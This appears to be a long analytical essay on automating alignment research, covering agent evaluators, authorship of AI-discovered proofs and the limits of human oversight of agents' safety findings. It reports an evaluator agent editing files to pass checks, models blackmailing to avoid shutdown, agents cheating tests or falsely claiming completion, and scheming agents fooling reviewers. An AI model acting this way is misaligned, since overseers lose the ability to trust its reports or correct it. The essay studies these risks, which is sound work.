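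Three people checked the same projects with the same checklist and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these (77%) and reported 51 others. The 77% is better evidence that it works than its agreement with the human judges on more than 80% of checklist items. MechEvalAgent passed about three-quarters of the items, and the people found fewer problems than it did, so a checker that passed everything would probably have agreed with them at least three-quarters of the time.

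Agreement fell to about 45% on average for two versions of the checker that could not run code, one of which saw only the report. The drop reflects many false alarms from both versions, especially about whether findings generalise. It shows that a checker limited to reading is a poor guide to which projects are sound, but it does not by itself show that such a checker would let bad research through.

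The three human judges all co-wrote the study. Each project had only one judge, so nobody knows how often two would have agreed. Nobody outside the team confirmed the 51 extra problems, though many should be easy to confirm, such as a missing file or a notebook that will not open. The 20 problems that only people found often required more judgement. In one case, an agent had reported a figure as an average over several tasks when it came from a single task.

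MechEvalAgent had faults of its own. Early versions sometimes edited a project's files to make it pass, until the researchers restricted their access. When the checklist was ambiguous, the agent tended to pass the project. To test reproducibility, it used a fresh session of the same model, which might repeat the original mistake. Its test of whether a finding generalises allowed up to three attempts to find suitable new models or data and required only one successful example.

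MechEvalAgent's main advantage is speed. The human judges took an average of 2.2 hours per project, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour for agents' projects and about an hour for humans' projects. That makes it useful for finding broken code and unsupported numbers before a person reads the report. Tan (2025), one of its creators, says in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that the bottleneck has moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them, and acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the evaluator.

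### The argument from testability

Tan calls interpretability "a dream problem for research agents". The experiments need only a model and some computing power, the tools already exist, and researchers can test many claims by changing the model. An interpretability agent can change any number inside a network and see the effect almost immediately, whereas geneticists spent years working out how a single DNA letter affects fat cells and still disagree about parts of the answer.

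A more ambitious version of this idea would be to reward agents for inventing new interpretability methods. One agent would develop a method for analysing a model, and a second agent would use it on tasks that the first has never seen. The first agent's reward would depend on how much the method improves the second agent's accuracy or reduces the computing power it needs. A suitable task might be to predict which of several training examples would improve the model most, since researchers can check the answer by training on each one. Researchers would not have to score descriptions, and a method that worked only on random quirks of one dataset should fail on the new tasks.

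This is a good argument for automating some interpretability research, because an agent with a reliable test can learn from its failures. But the test has to measure the right thing, and even an intervention can mislead. Suppose researchers switch off a proposed "deception circuit" and the model makes fewer false statements. They may have found the circuit, or they may have damaged the model so much that it makes fewer statements of any kind. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* calls such an effect "necessary but insufficient" and proposes further checks, such as whether the effect survives rewording and is absent in similar cases where the mechanism plays no part.

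Averages can also hide mistakes. Researchers sometimes test a proposed circuit by scrambling everything outside it and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. If the scrambled model does worse on half the inputs and better by the same amount on the other half, its average performance does not change, and the circuit would seem to explain the model's behaviour completely even though it is wrong about nearly every input.

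The more basic objection is that a claim can pass every test and still have little bearing on safety. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. A developer who knows how a model completes "John gave a drink to" still doesn't know whether it would deceive its users. A safety assessment often needs to show that something, such as a hidden goal, is absent in every situation the model might encounter. If a model misbehaves on one input in a million, a test on 10,000 random inputs has only about a 1% chance of including such an input.

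The proposed reward for new methods has a similar gap because it works only for tasks whose answers a program can verify. Nobody can write such a task for "find out whether this model is scheming" without already knowing the answer. A method that is excellent at predicting which training examples help might also be good at detecting scheming, but success at the first is only a proxy for success at the second. Using another model to judge the answers would not solve this, since an agent could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

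*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that current tools for reading a model's internals give interpretability agents no clear gains on the tasks closest to safety. Agents can also investigate a model just by questioning it and observing its behaviour, so an internal method is worth using only if it works better than that.

Researchers can run a test closer to the safety question by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking an agent to find it without telling the agent what it is. The researchers know the right answer, and the agent cannot have memorised it. They can also include models with nothing planted, to see how often the agent reports a problem that isn't there. It is still uncertain whether an agent that finds planted behaviours would also find one that arose by itself in training, because that behaviour might look quite different inside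 the network.

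## When a person can answer for a finding a machine made

An agent's finding can pass a good test before anyone understands it, and somebody then has to decide whether to vouch for it. Vouching for a finding is part of being its author. The author usually had the idea, can explain and defend it, and is accountable for it, which means investigating when someone questions the work and bearing the consequences if it is wrong. A scientist working alone does all of this, but when AI agents do research, these roles can fall to different parties. An agent can have an idea and often explain it, but it has no career that a mistake could harm. A company can accept responsibility for a proof that none of its staff has followed.

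*What's the point of authors?* divides the functions of authorship more finely, into allocating credit, constructing a speaker, helping readers judge credibility, supporting accountability and creating an intellectual marketplace. A developer who relies on a safety finding needs to know whose judgement they are trusting and who will look into it if something seems wrong, but they don't need to know who deserves the credit.

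### Knowledge that rests on trust

Long before AI, scientists relied on findings they could not vouch for. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, as long as they have good reason to think someone else has it. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence, or in such cases only the group knows. Almassi (2007) points out in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* that Hardwig repeatedly observed that he himself believed many things for which he had no evidence.

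The philosophers Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg doubted that a paper from a very large collaboration has an author in the usual sense. People at many sites make small judgement calls, such as which patients to include or how to handle missing data. Each call trades one kind of error against another, and different sites may make the trade differently. As a result, there may be nobody who can justify the whole paper, even if every contributor is honest and competent.

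The 2014 paper from GIANT, the genetics consortium whose data led to the mistaken evidence about natural selection and height, had hundreds of authors. Each local team could defend its own analysis. But the teams saw only their own data, and the central analysts who combined the results saw only summaries, so no author was well placed to notice the slight bias from ancestry.

### What journals require

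The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules many journals follow, requires an author to contribute substantially to the work, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for all of the work. According to ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, every named member of a large group should meet all four conditions and be able to take public responsibility for the work. Few members of a consortium like GIANT could explain every part of its work, but the rules allow authors to rely on colleagues as long as they know who is responsible for which part and have confidence in them.

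ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. According to Enago's summary for researchers, *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations*, AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the accuracy and integrity of the work. Longwoods' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, one publisher's version of the rules, also requires authors to disclose any use of AI and makes humans responsible for anything AI helped produce.

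If a statistician did part of a paper, the other authors can rely on the statistician to answer for it. If an agent did that part, one of the authors has to answer for it, because the agent can't. The four conditions for authorship don't require that person to have had the idea, since analysing or interpreting the data also counts as a substantial contribution.

### A proof that people rebuilt

Mathematics is a good place to test these distinctions because a program can check a proof whoever wrote it. 3SUM is the problem of finding whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and most specialists believed that no method could lower the exponent. They believed the same about finding the shortest route between every pair of *n* points in a network, which takes about *n*³ steps by the textbook method. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic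 APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent would save only about 1% of the steps. The result matters because researchers had relied on the assumption that these two problems were hard to argue that many others were too.

An internal Anthropic model found the algorithm. An employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that depend on a related problem being hard, but it instead found a faster way to solve that problem. The model produced 16 million tokens (word fragments) in the session with no human input.

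The algorithm computes selected entries of a matrix product. Multiplying a matrix of *N* rows and *D* columns by one of *D* rows and *N* columns gives *N*² entries. Suppose someone wants only *N*²/√*D* of them. Computing them separately takes *D* multiplications per entry, or *N*²√*D* in total. Don Coppersmith's 1982 method computes the whole product with slightly more than *N*² multiplications. The new algorithm starts from Coppersmith's method but skips the operations needed only for unwanted entries. If *D* is small enough compared with *N*, this reduces the total to about *N*²/*D*^0.063. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn 3SUM and the shortest-paths problem into problems of this kind.

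Anthropic gave the algorithm to Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams in September 2026 under a confidentiality agreement. They simplified it, replaced one of the model's steps with results already in the literature, and extended the method to answer requests for single entries when those requests aren't known in advance. They also explained its limits. For example, it does not help when *D* is larger than about *N*^0.12, and it gives no faster way to decide whether three of *n* points lie on a line. They take full responsibility for the paper, although they used Claude to help write it and check details.

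Anthropic's model checked the main results in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof, only after the paper was finished. The list of checked results does not include the versions of the problems that use real numbers instead of integers. For those, readers have to trust the two authors or work through the argument themselves.

So Alman and Vassilevska Williams can check the result, explain it and answer for it, though they did not find it. The idea was not entirely the model's, since the two had tried similar approaches with other matrix identities, without success. Vassilevska Williams later gave two public Claude models Coppersmith's paper and notes from an earlier attempt, and each refuted a closely related set of conjectures in under half an hour. Without the notes, both models failed in three tries.

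Other specialists have since built on the result. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gives a different algorithm for 3SUM and extends the approach to sums of any odd number of terms above three. Many readers will trust the proof without checking it. The blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) begins by assuming that the recent proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic are correct. It then reproduces a note from two years earlier, whose writer believed the 3SUM hypothesis partly because many people had tried and failed to refute it. That writer was also trusting other experts, and the trust turned out to be misplaced.

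People have done less to understand another Anthropic result. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the long-held belief that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Lean has checked the proof. The paper's web page labels it "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts", and lists Anthropic as the author. Anthropic is accountable for the result, but the second label implies that nobody could yet explain all of it.

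### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture concerned maps that move points around using polynomial formulas. It held that if such a map can be undone in the neighbourhood of every point, it can be undone everywhere. In 2026, someone using the AI model Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions. The map sends the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a new point with these coordinates:

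(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the destination alone doesn't determine where a point started. A reader can check this by hand. A slightly longer calculation shows that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, which guarantees that the map can be undone locally.

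Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls this verification extremely quick but writes that the construction looks like "a massive miracle". For the determinant to be constant, up to 1,329 coefficients have to vanish, while a general polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Others then explained the example geometrically, and Tao rewrote the explanation to rely on as few coincidences as he could, though a few remarkable ones remain. People could therefore check the counterexample before they could explain it, and nobody needed to answer for it because no reader had to take anyone's word that it was correct.

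### A human proof with errors in it

Most mathematics is much harder to check than that. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. About 100 mathematicians proved the theorem that lists them all, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Mathematicians who used the theorem depended on their colleagues in the way Hardwig described.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents that rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days. Most of the errors found in the published work were minor, but 34 departures from the published record needed real attention. The most substantial involved a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) notes that the theorem was true but its published proof was wrong. The team proved it by another route.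 People fully qualified to author this work had published the faulty proof, and only a machine check exposed the error.

The Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups is 43.1 million lines long, which would take about four years to read at one line per second for eight hours a day. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 people by role, eight of them as mathematical contributors, and no agents. Those people can answer for how they ran the project. Specialists understand the strategy of the original proof, which the new one follows, but anyone who relies on the individual steps now relies on Lean. This is an improvement because Lean checks every line in the same way and other people can rerun the check.

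### The right theorem

Lean cannot check whether a formal theorem means what people think it means. In 2026, OpenAI gave a committee of five experts a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. The proof partly answers a prize problem, and one committee member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of that problem.

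Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, described the hard question as "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". Douglas and colleagues had spent early November comparing the formal definitions with the ones physicists and mathematicians normally use. They found that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

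The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. That is unfair to the people who did the work and makes the proof harder to assess because readers cannot easily see which parts are new.

The committee can answer for the claim that OpenAI proved the right theorem. Explaining the whole proof is a bigger task, and the committee plans meetings to help physicists understand it. OpenAI is still accountable for the proof and the missing credit.

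### What carries over to alignment

Proof checkers can help with alignment claims that people know how to state exactly, but the statement can easily be too weak. Suppose a developer proves that an agent can never delete a log file. An agent that turns off logging before it acts satisfies the theorem and leaves no record. The developer could prove instead that the log contains every command the agent runs, but the agent might then hide a harmful action inside an ordinary-looking program. The Yang–Mills committee could compare its theorem with standards physicists already accepted, but alignment researchers have no accepted formal definition of "this model is not scheming".

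Most alignment findings are experimental results rather than proofs. A proof is valid no matter how many attempts failed before it, but the best score from a long search is partly luck. Rebuilding the winning method lets a person explain the idea, but to defend the score they also need to know how many methods the agents tried and what happened to the others. The frozen method papers from Anthropic's August study help provide that record.

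Trust is also harder to justify. Hardwig's argument requires the expert to be honest as well as competent. People can test an agent's competence on problems with known answers, but alignment research often has to establish whether agents are honest. Accepting an agent's assurance that its successor is safe would assume part of what the research is supposed to show.

### Whether rebuilding a result makes someone its author

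Someone who reconstructs an agent's result can author it in every sense that matters for relying on it, though having the idea first is a separate achievement. Alman and Vassilevska Williams made this distinction by stating on the first page of their paper that Claude discovered the algorithm.

One objection is that reconstruction is easy to fake, even unintentionally. A person can put an agent's clear explanation in their own words and mistakenly feel they understand it. A better test is whether they can do something the explanation did not do for them, such as correcting a mistake or saying where the result fails. Alman and Vassilevska Williams did this when they extended the algorithm and listed the problems it leaves untouched. This is still imperfect evidence, because a person can now ask an AI for the extension too. A live discussion with a critic, without the agent, would be harder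 to fake.

Signing a paper is much weaker evidence. Many colleagues of the Duke researchers signed joint papers and were in principle accountable for them, but this did not help catch the errors.

### The case for doing without human authors

If the checks are good enough, requiring a human author may add little. The Jacobian counterexample was valid before Tao explained it. The faulty argument in the classification had human authors, and so did the false account of the serotonin gene and depression. Doctors could rely on trials of ezetimibe without knowing the drug's target. Requiring that a person be able to author every finding would also limit research to the speed at which people can absorb it.

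Mathematicians can accept much of this and still want to understand their subject. *Illustration beyond Proof* (Stange and Harriss, 2026) describes making mathematical pictures as one of the things human mathematicians do beyond writing proofs. This is a reason to value understanding for its own sake, but a developer deciding whether to use a result needs a different reason to value understanding it.

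The better reason is that somebody has to judge whether the checks are good enough. For the classification, that means reading a theorem and its definitions, which are far shorter than the proof. For Yang–Mills theory, it took five specialists to see that the first test was too weak. With good checks, people therefore have to author only the statement and the tests, rather than the whole proof.

The saving is smaller for alignment experiments because their tests are much less complete, as the August study's audit of deception showed. Someone who understands how a method works is more likely to guess which situations the benchmarks left out. If a failure would do little harm and be easy to notice, as with a method for making a model format its answers correctly, a developer can reasonably rely on tests alone. An overall safety assessment needs a human author much more, because a mistake in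 it might go unnoticed until the model had done serious harm.

Such an assessment would also resemble a consortium paper, with agents in place of the local teams. Each part might have someone who could defend it, while nobody could defend how the parts were combined, which is the step where GIANT's small errors became large. The developer would therefore need to make someone answerable for the combination and give that person the underlying data as well as the agents' summaries.

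## The argument that human checking will miss serious errors

Making someone answerable for a safety assessment helps only if that person can tell when it is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people often won't be able to, even when the agents doing the research have no hidden aims. They worry about research that convinces everyone but is wrong. They set aside sabotage by a scheming agent, and they also set aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next model, because the developers would then know they had failed.

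The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can directly observe whether a powerful model is safe, so researchers have to judge it through proxies.
2. People make systematic mistakes in that judgement.
3. People will find mistakes in agents' research harder to spot than mistakes in human research.
4. A developer who acts on a wrong assessment may not get a chance to correct it.

If all four premises hold, a developer could check a dangerous model at length, sincerely conclude that it is safe, and deploy it. The history of genetics and drug discovery supports some of them much better than others.

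### Judging safety through proxies

Alignment research is more like drug screening than genetics, because it relies on proxies, while geneticists can usually measure the trait itself. Drug companies eventually learn how good their proxies are by giving the surviving candidates to patients, but AI developers have no equivalent trial that is safe to run.

The premise is weaker for everyday failings. Users notice when a chatbot flatters them or invents a source, and developers can fix the problem and see whether the complaints stop. Leike reports progress on more serious behaviour too. In *Alignment is not solved*, he describes automated audits, like those Anthropic ran with Petri, as very imperfect but the best measure available. Early in 2025, most leading models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added some training data targeting this kind of behaviour,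 and the rate in its tests fell to almost zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

A model might behave well in such a test only because it recognises the test. Leike thinks this effect is fairly minor. When his colleagues removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more suspicious of tests, the model became less suspicious and better behaved. This is decent evidence about current models, but it comes from test scenarios and covers only the kinds of suspicion researchers can detect.

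### How well people judge research

Experts have made many bad judgements, including those about the serotonin gene and in the outside review at Duke. Geneticists largely solved their problem by relying less on judgement and more on a strict significance threshold. How far alignment researchers can do the same depends on how much of their work has a measurable answer.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a score improved. In what he calls normal science, which includes biology, physics and mathematics, they use experiments and formal reasoning. Conceptual research, which worries him most, includes philosophy and forecasts of the distant future.

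He classes most experimental alignment work as normal science, and even considers it "an unusually empowered empirical discipline", because researchers can inspect and alter anything inside a model and run experiments at the speed of a computer. But he accepts that a safety case, the argument that a particular system is safe enough, is at least partly conceptual, since someone has to combine very different kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about this same step, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

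Carlsmith's optimism about normal science should also account for how long errors can take to correct. The candidate-gene studies of depression had experiments, statistics and testable predictions, so they were normal science by his definition. Researchers eventually corrected their errors, but a developer who has to decide about a model this year cannot wait for a slow correction.

Leike's main reply to the premise is that judging work is easier than producing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he gives the example of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on accepting the top-rated papers 94% of the time.

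Much of the 77% agreement could arise by chance. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree on about 63%. At 77% agreement, each committee would reject 46% of the papers that the other accepted. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees are right, because they can agree to accept a flawed paper when both miss the same error. The cancer papers that Amgen could not confirm had all passed review.

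The forum post *Note on something from the superalignment section* points out that even if Leike's principle is true, evaluation may not be easier than generation by enough to change what people can automate. For some claims, evaluation is clearly harder. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. The same is true of drug candidates and of the claim that a training method will keep a model honest in situations nobody has tested.

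Leike acknowledged two relevant exceptions. One is work designed to mislead the evaluator. For example, a malicious system could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would approve the code. The other is work that the evaluator cannot safely test. If a program might be dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding what is wrong with it.

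### Why agents' mistakes may be harder to spot

Developers train agents partly on human approval. This makes errors rarer only if reviewers notice them, because errors they miss don't reduce the agent's reward. One commenter on Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* calls this the main problem with the plan, because a search for proposals that look good to a reviewer also finds proposals that fool the reviewer.

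Suppose a body of research contains 100 errors, half of them obvious and half subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, so they catch 50 and miss 50. Training on their feedback then removes 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Of the 50 errors that remain, reviewers catch nine and miss 41. The number of errors they miss for each one they catch has risen from one to between four and five.

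Approval training therefore makes the number of errors found a poor indicator of how many remain. But in this example, missed errors fell from 50 to 41, so the research improved even though its mistakes became harder to spot. It would get worse if agents learned to make persuasive errors they would not otherwise have made, or if they produced so much more research that the total number of missed errors rose. Both could easily happen. Bowkis and colleagues say only that agents' research could contain more errors than human research.

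The comparison with genetics is weak here because nature does not adapt to the checker. A DNA variant stays the same when geneticists adopt a stricter threshold, and a coloured compound that distorts one assay cannot adapt to distort the next. Human researchers do adapt, for example to journals' preference for positive results, but training can give an agent far more verdicts to adapt to than a scientist gets in a career.

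Current agents sometimes cheat or make false claims when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports on two models from April 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Those tasks leave an agent no honest way to succeed, so the rates on ordinary work should be far lower, and both companies have since released newer models. People can also catch most errors of this kind fairly easily at present. The concern is that agents may do the same on questions where nobody can look up the answer.

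Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", a name that could reveal the test to the model being tested. A reviewer might never think to check the file name. Similarly, Excel turned gene names into dates, a mistake no human copyist would have made, but once researchers knew about it, they could search for it automatically. Unfamiliar mistakes may be easy to find once somebody has noticed the first one, but the first one may be hard to notice.

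Volume is a more immediate problem. People needed 2.2 hours per project in the MechEvalAgent trial. At that rate, one person would need about two working years to read all 1,601 methods from Anthropic's August study. Reviewers who have to hurry will also miss more errors.

Scientists in other fields already report a shift of this kind. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines records of AI use with a survey of 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more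 than a quarter.

So checking has used up part of the gain, but for most of these scientists only a small part. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, and it cannot show whether their checks catch the errors that matter. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, offer a little evidence about where the effort goes. In ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists, the scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request needed more expertise. That is a sensible way to spend limited attention. (The messages don't show what the scientists checked elsewhere.)

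Alignment researchers avoid much of this bottleneck because experiments on models need no animals or chemicals. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up each field according to how well the field can remove its validation bottlenecks, and mathematics is ahead because computers can check proofs. Alignment has removed only some of its bottlenecks. Running another test is easy, but deciding whether it measures the right thing takes as long as it did before. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) similarly predicts that, in most sciences, validation and trust will be among the constraints that remain once reasoning is abundant.

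Finally, some solutions may rest on arguments that people cannot follow at all. Genetics and drug discovery provide little evidence about this, because people did the research in those fields. For now, this concern applies to future systems, since specialists could still follow the alignment methods that agents found in 2026.

### Ten papers that agree

Bowkis and colleagues think an assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. They imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how models behave, such as the theory that an AI assistant acts like a character it has learned to play from human writing. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong.

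Suppose each paper reports "safe" with probability 0.9 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is not. One "safe" report multiplies the odds that the model is safe by three (0.9/0.3). If the papers are independent, ten "safe" reports multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, so someone who started with even odds ends up at about 59,000 to 1.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that in this case every paper reports "safe" with probability 0.9 whether or not the model is safe. The chance that an unsafe model gets ten reports of "safe" is then

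0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035

A safe model gets ten such reports with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The odds that the model is safe are therefore only about 10 to 1. This means the chance that it is unsafe is 9%, compared with 0.002% in the first calculation.

The table shows the odds that the model is safe after different numbers of papers, all reporting "safe".

| Papers | Independent | 1% chance that a shared assumption is false | 10% chance |
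|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 243 | 71 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 99.8 | 10.0 |
| 100 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 100 | 10 |

If *q* is the chance that the assumption is false, no number of papers can push the odds above 1/*q*. After ten papers, another ninety add almost nothing, but reducing the doubt about the assumption from 10% to 1% raises the odds tenfold. A single extra paper that reports "safe" without relying on the assumption raises the odds from 10 to 30. Agreement among the ten papers should also make a reader somewhat more suspicious of the assumption they share. In this example, it raises the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 18%.

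Genetic studies of height strongly support this part of the argument. Most of their estimates were accurate, but a small shared bias seriously distorted the overall result, and researchers discovered it using separate data from UK Biobank. Alignment researchers should look for similarly independent evidence and value it far more than another paper of the usual kind.

Real papers don't come with these probabilities, and the hardest assumptions to handle are the ones nobody has noticed. Safety engineers sometimes draw a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of how pieces of evidence depend on each other, but it can include only the links someone has thought of. Comparing papers in pairs can also miss links. If two people each toss a fair coin and a third records whether the tosses match, any two of the three results are independent, but together they determine the third. Links can also appear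 suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at the same time.

Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times. That would remove lucky results, but replications by the same model, under the same assumptions, would miss errors that come from the model or those assumptions. A reader's comment on *Alignment is not solved* argues that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that a field relying on one model, or a few similar ones, loses much of that protection. The comment adds that small judgements, such as what to plot or which pattern to mention, are made throughout a project, so nobody can check them separately. Using models from several companies would help, though how much depends on how differently those companies train them.

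### Whether anyone can correct a wrong assessment

Geneticists took about twenty years to reject the claims about the serotonin gene and about seven to find the error in the height studies. Those delays did harm, but researchers could still correct the record. Carlsmith contrasts safety work with ordinary AI engineering, where a team can retry a failed training run. If a safety case that was supposed to prevent a catastrophe fails, there may be no second attempt.

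Alignment researchers can check doubtful results more easily than geneticists could. Refuting the claims about the serotonin gene took data on hundreds of thousands of people, while someone who doubts an alignment result can often retrain the model and have an answer the same day. A mistake that lasted seven years in genetics might last a few weeks in alignment research. But people still need to find the mistake before they act on it. Duke opened its first trial within about a year of the first questions, and a developer that releases a new model every few months leaves even less time to find mistakes.

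Leike expects the change from today's models to automated researchers to be "pretty continuous", which would let developers adjust their safeguards as they go. Gradual release, like running small drug trials before large ones, catches failures that already appear on a small scale. It would protect much less against a model that behaves well only while it has little power, or against a flaw in the research that becomes dangerous only at a higher level of ability. Each assessment would also rely partly on the previous agent's work, so later assessments could repeat an early mistake without exposing it.

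Whether a wrong assessment would be irreversible therefore depends on what future models can do and how quickly developers give them power. The historical record cannot settle that, because a geneticist's mistake never removed anyone's ability to fix it. But even a modest chance of an uncorrectable mistake justifies a much higher standard than geneticists needed.

### Splitting the judgement into parts

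Scalable oversight means using AI to help people supervise work they could not judge alone. In the simplest version, one model criticises another's output. Leike explains the appeal in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large program, but if a model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real.

There is some evidence that a model's critiques help people find flaws. In an experiment that Leike describes in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, people found 50% more flaws with the critiques than without. He was surprised that they helped so much, because the model was less than superhuman and people did not find the task hard. For the same reasons, the result is only weak evidence about tasks too hard for the human checkers. A model also cannot report a flaw that it doesn't detect.

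In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. But the debaters could quote the story, which contained the answer, and no such text exists to settle whether a model is scheming.

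Carlsmith doubts that splitting a task into small parts and having AI systems debate each one can close a very wide gap in expertise. He expects that a huge team of ordinary online workers using these methods would struggle to evaluate a new piece of string theory. But he also points out that developers at first need to judge only research at the level of the best human experts, not superhuman work, so the gap they face is considerably smaller.

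Bowkis and colleagues object more specifically that some parts of a split task will still need difficult judgements. Someone assessing a model, for example, might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model is to a large one trained normally. Experts could disagree about that as much as about the original question. Splitting the task is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

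Combining the parts is even harder. Debate was designed for claims that break down into a chain of deductive steps, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on each other. In the example of the ten papers, a person could judge every paper correctly and still arrive at 59,000 to 1.

Leike later reported that Anthropic's work on scalable oversight concentrated on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had reliable answers don't benefit much from reasoning, which would make them a poor place to look for improvement. He doesn't consider this fatal, because researchers can measure progress in many areas of alignment, and decisions that need research taste take up very little of their time. But a quick decision can matter more than all the other work. Choosing a proxy may take an afternoon, and months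 of automated research can depend on it.

### Practising where the answer is known

Carlsmith gives an example of why people should examine the process behind a piece of research as well as the result. A suspect's detailed, consistent alibi counts as evidence because most people could not invent one so good. If the suspect were brilliant enough to invent it, the alibi would prove very little. Similarly, a well-argued safety paper is weaker evidence for its conclusion if the agent that wrote it could have argued the opposite just as well.

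He proposes studying an agent on questions that people can judge to learn how far to trust it on questions that they cannot. Researchers might train a model on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones, and use the results to predict its performance on problems too hard for the researchers themselves. They could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and ask physicists from other fields to recover those results with the model's help. They could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see which forms of assistance help readers find them.

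Bowkis and colleagues recommend very similar experiments, so people on both sides of the argument agree about much of what to do next. One proposal is to have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team, with AI help, tries to find them. The agent could hide errors like those in the genetic and medical cases, such as swapped labels, lists that have slipped by a row, and a slight bias that every dataset shares. The original files would make a poor test because models have probably read about those scandals in training, but researchers could plant the same errors in new data.

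These are mostly proposals so far. The closest to a result in alignment is the trial of MechEvalAgent, which caught most of the problems that people found. Good performance on questions with known answers is also only a proxy for good performance on questions without them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design a better test. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may learn to predict their results without getting any better at designing a new one. And a scheming agent could behave well on every question it expected people to be able to check.

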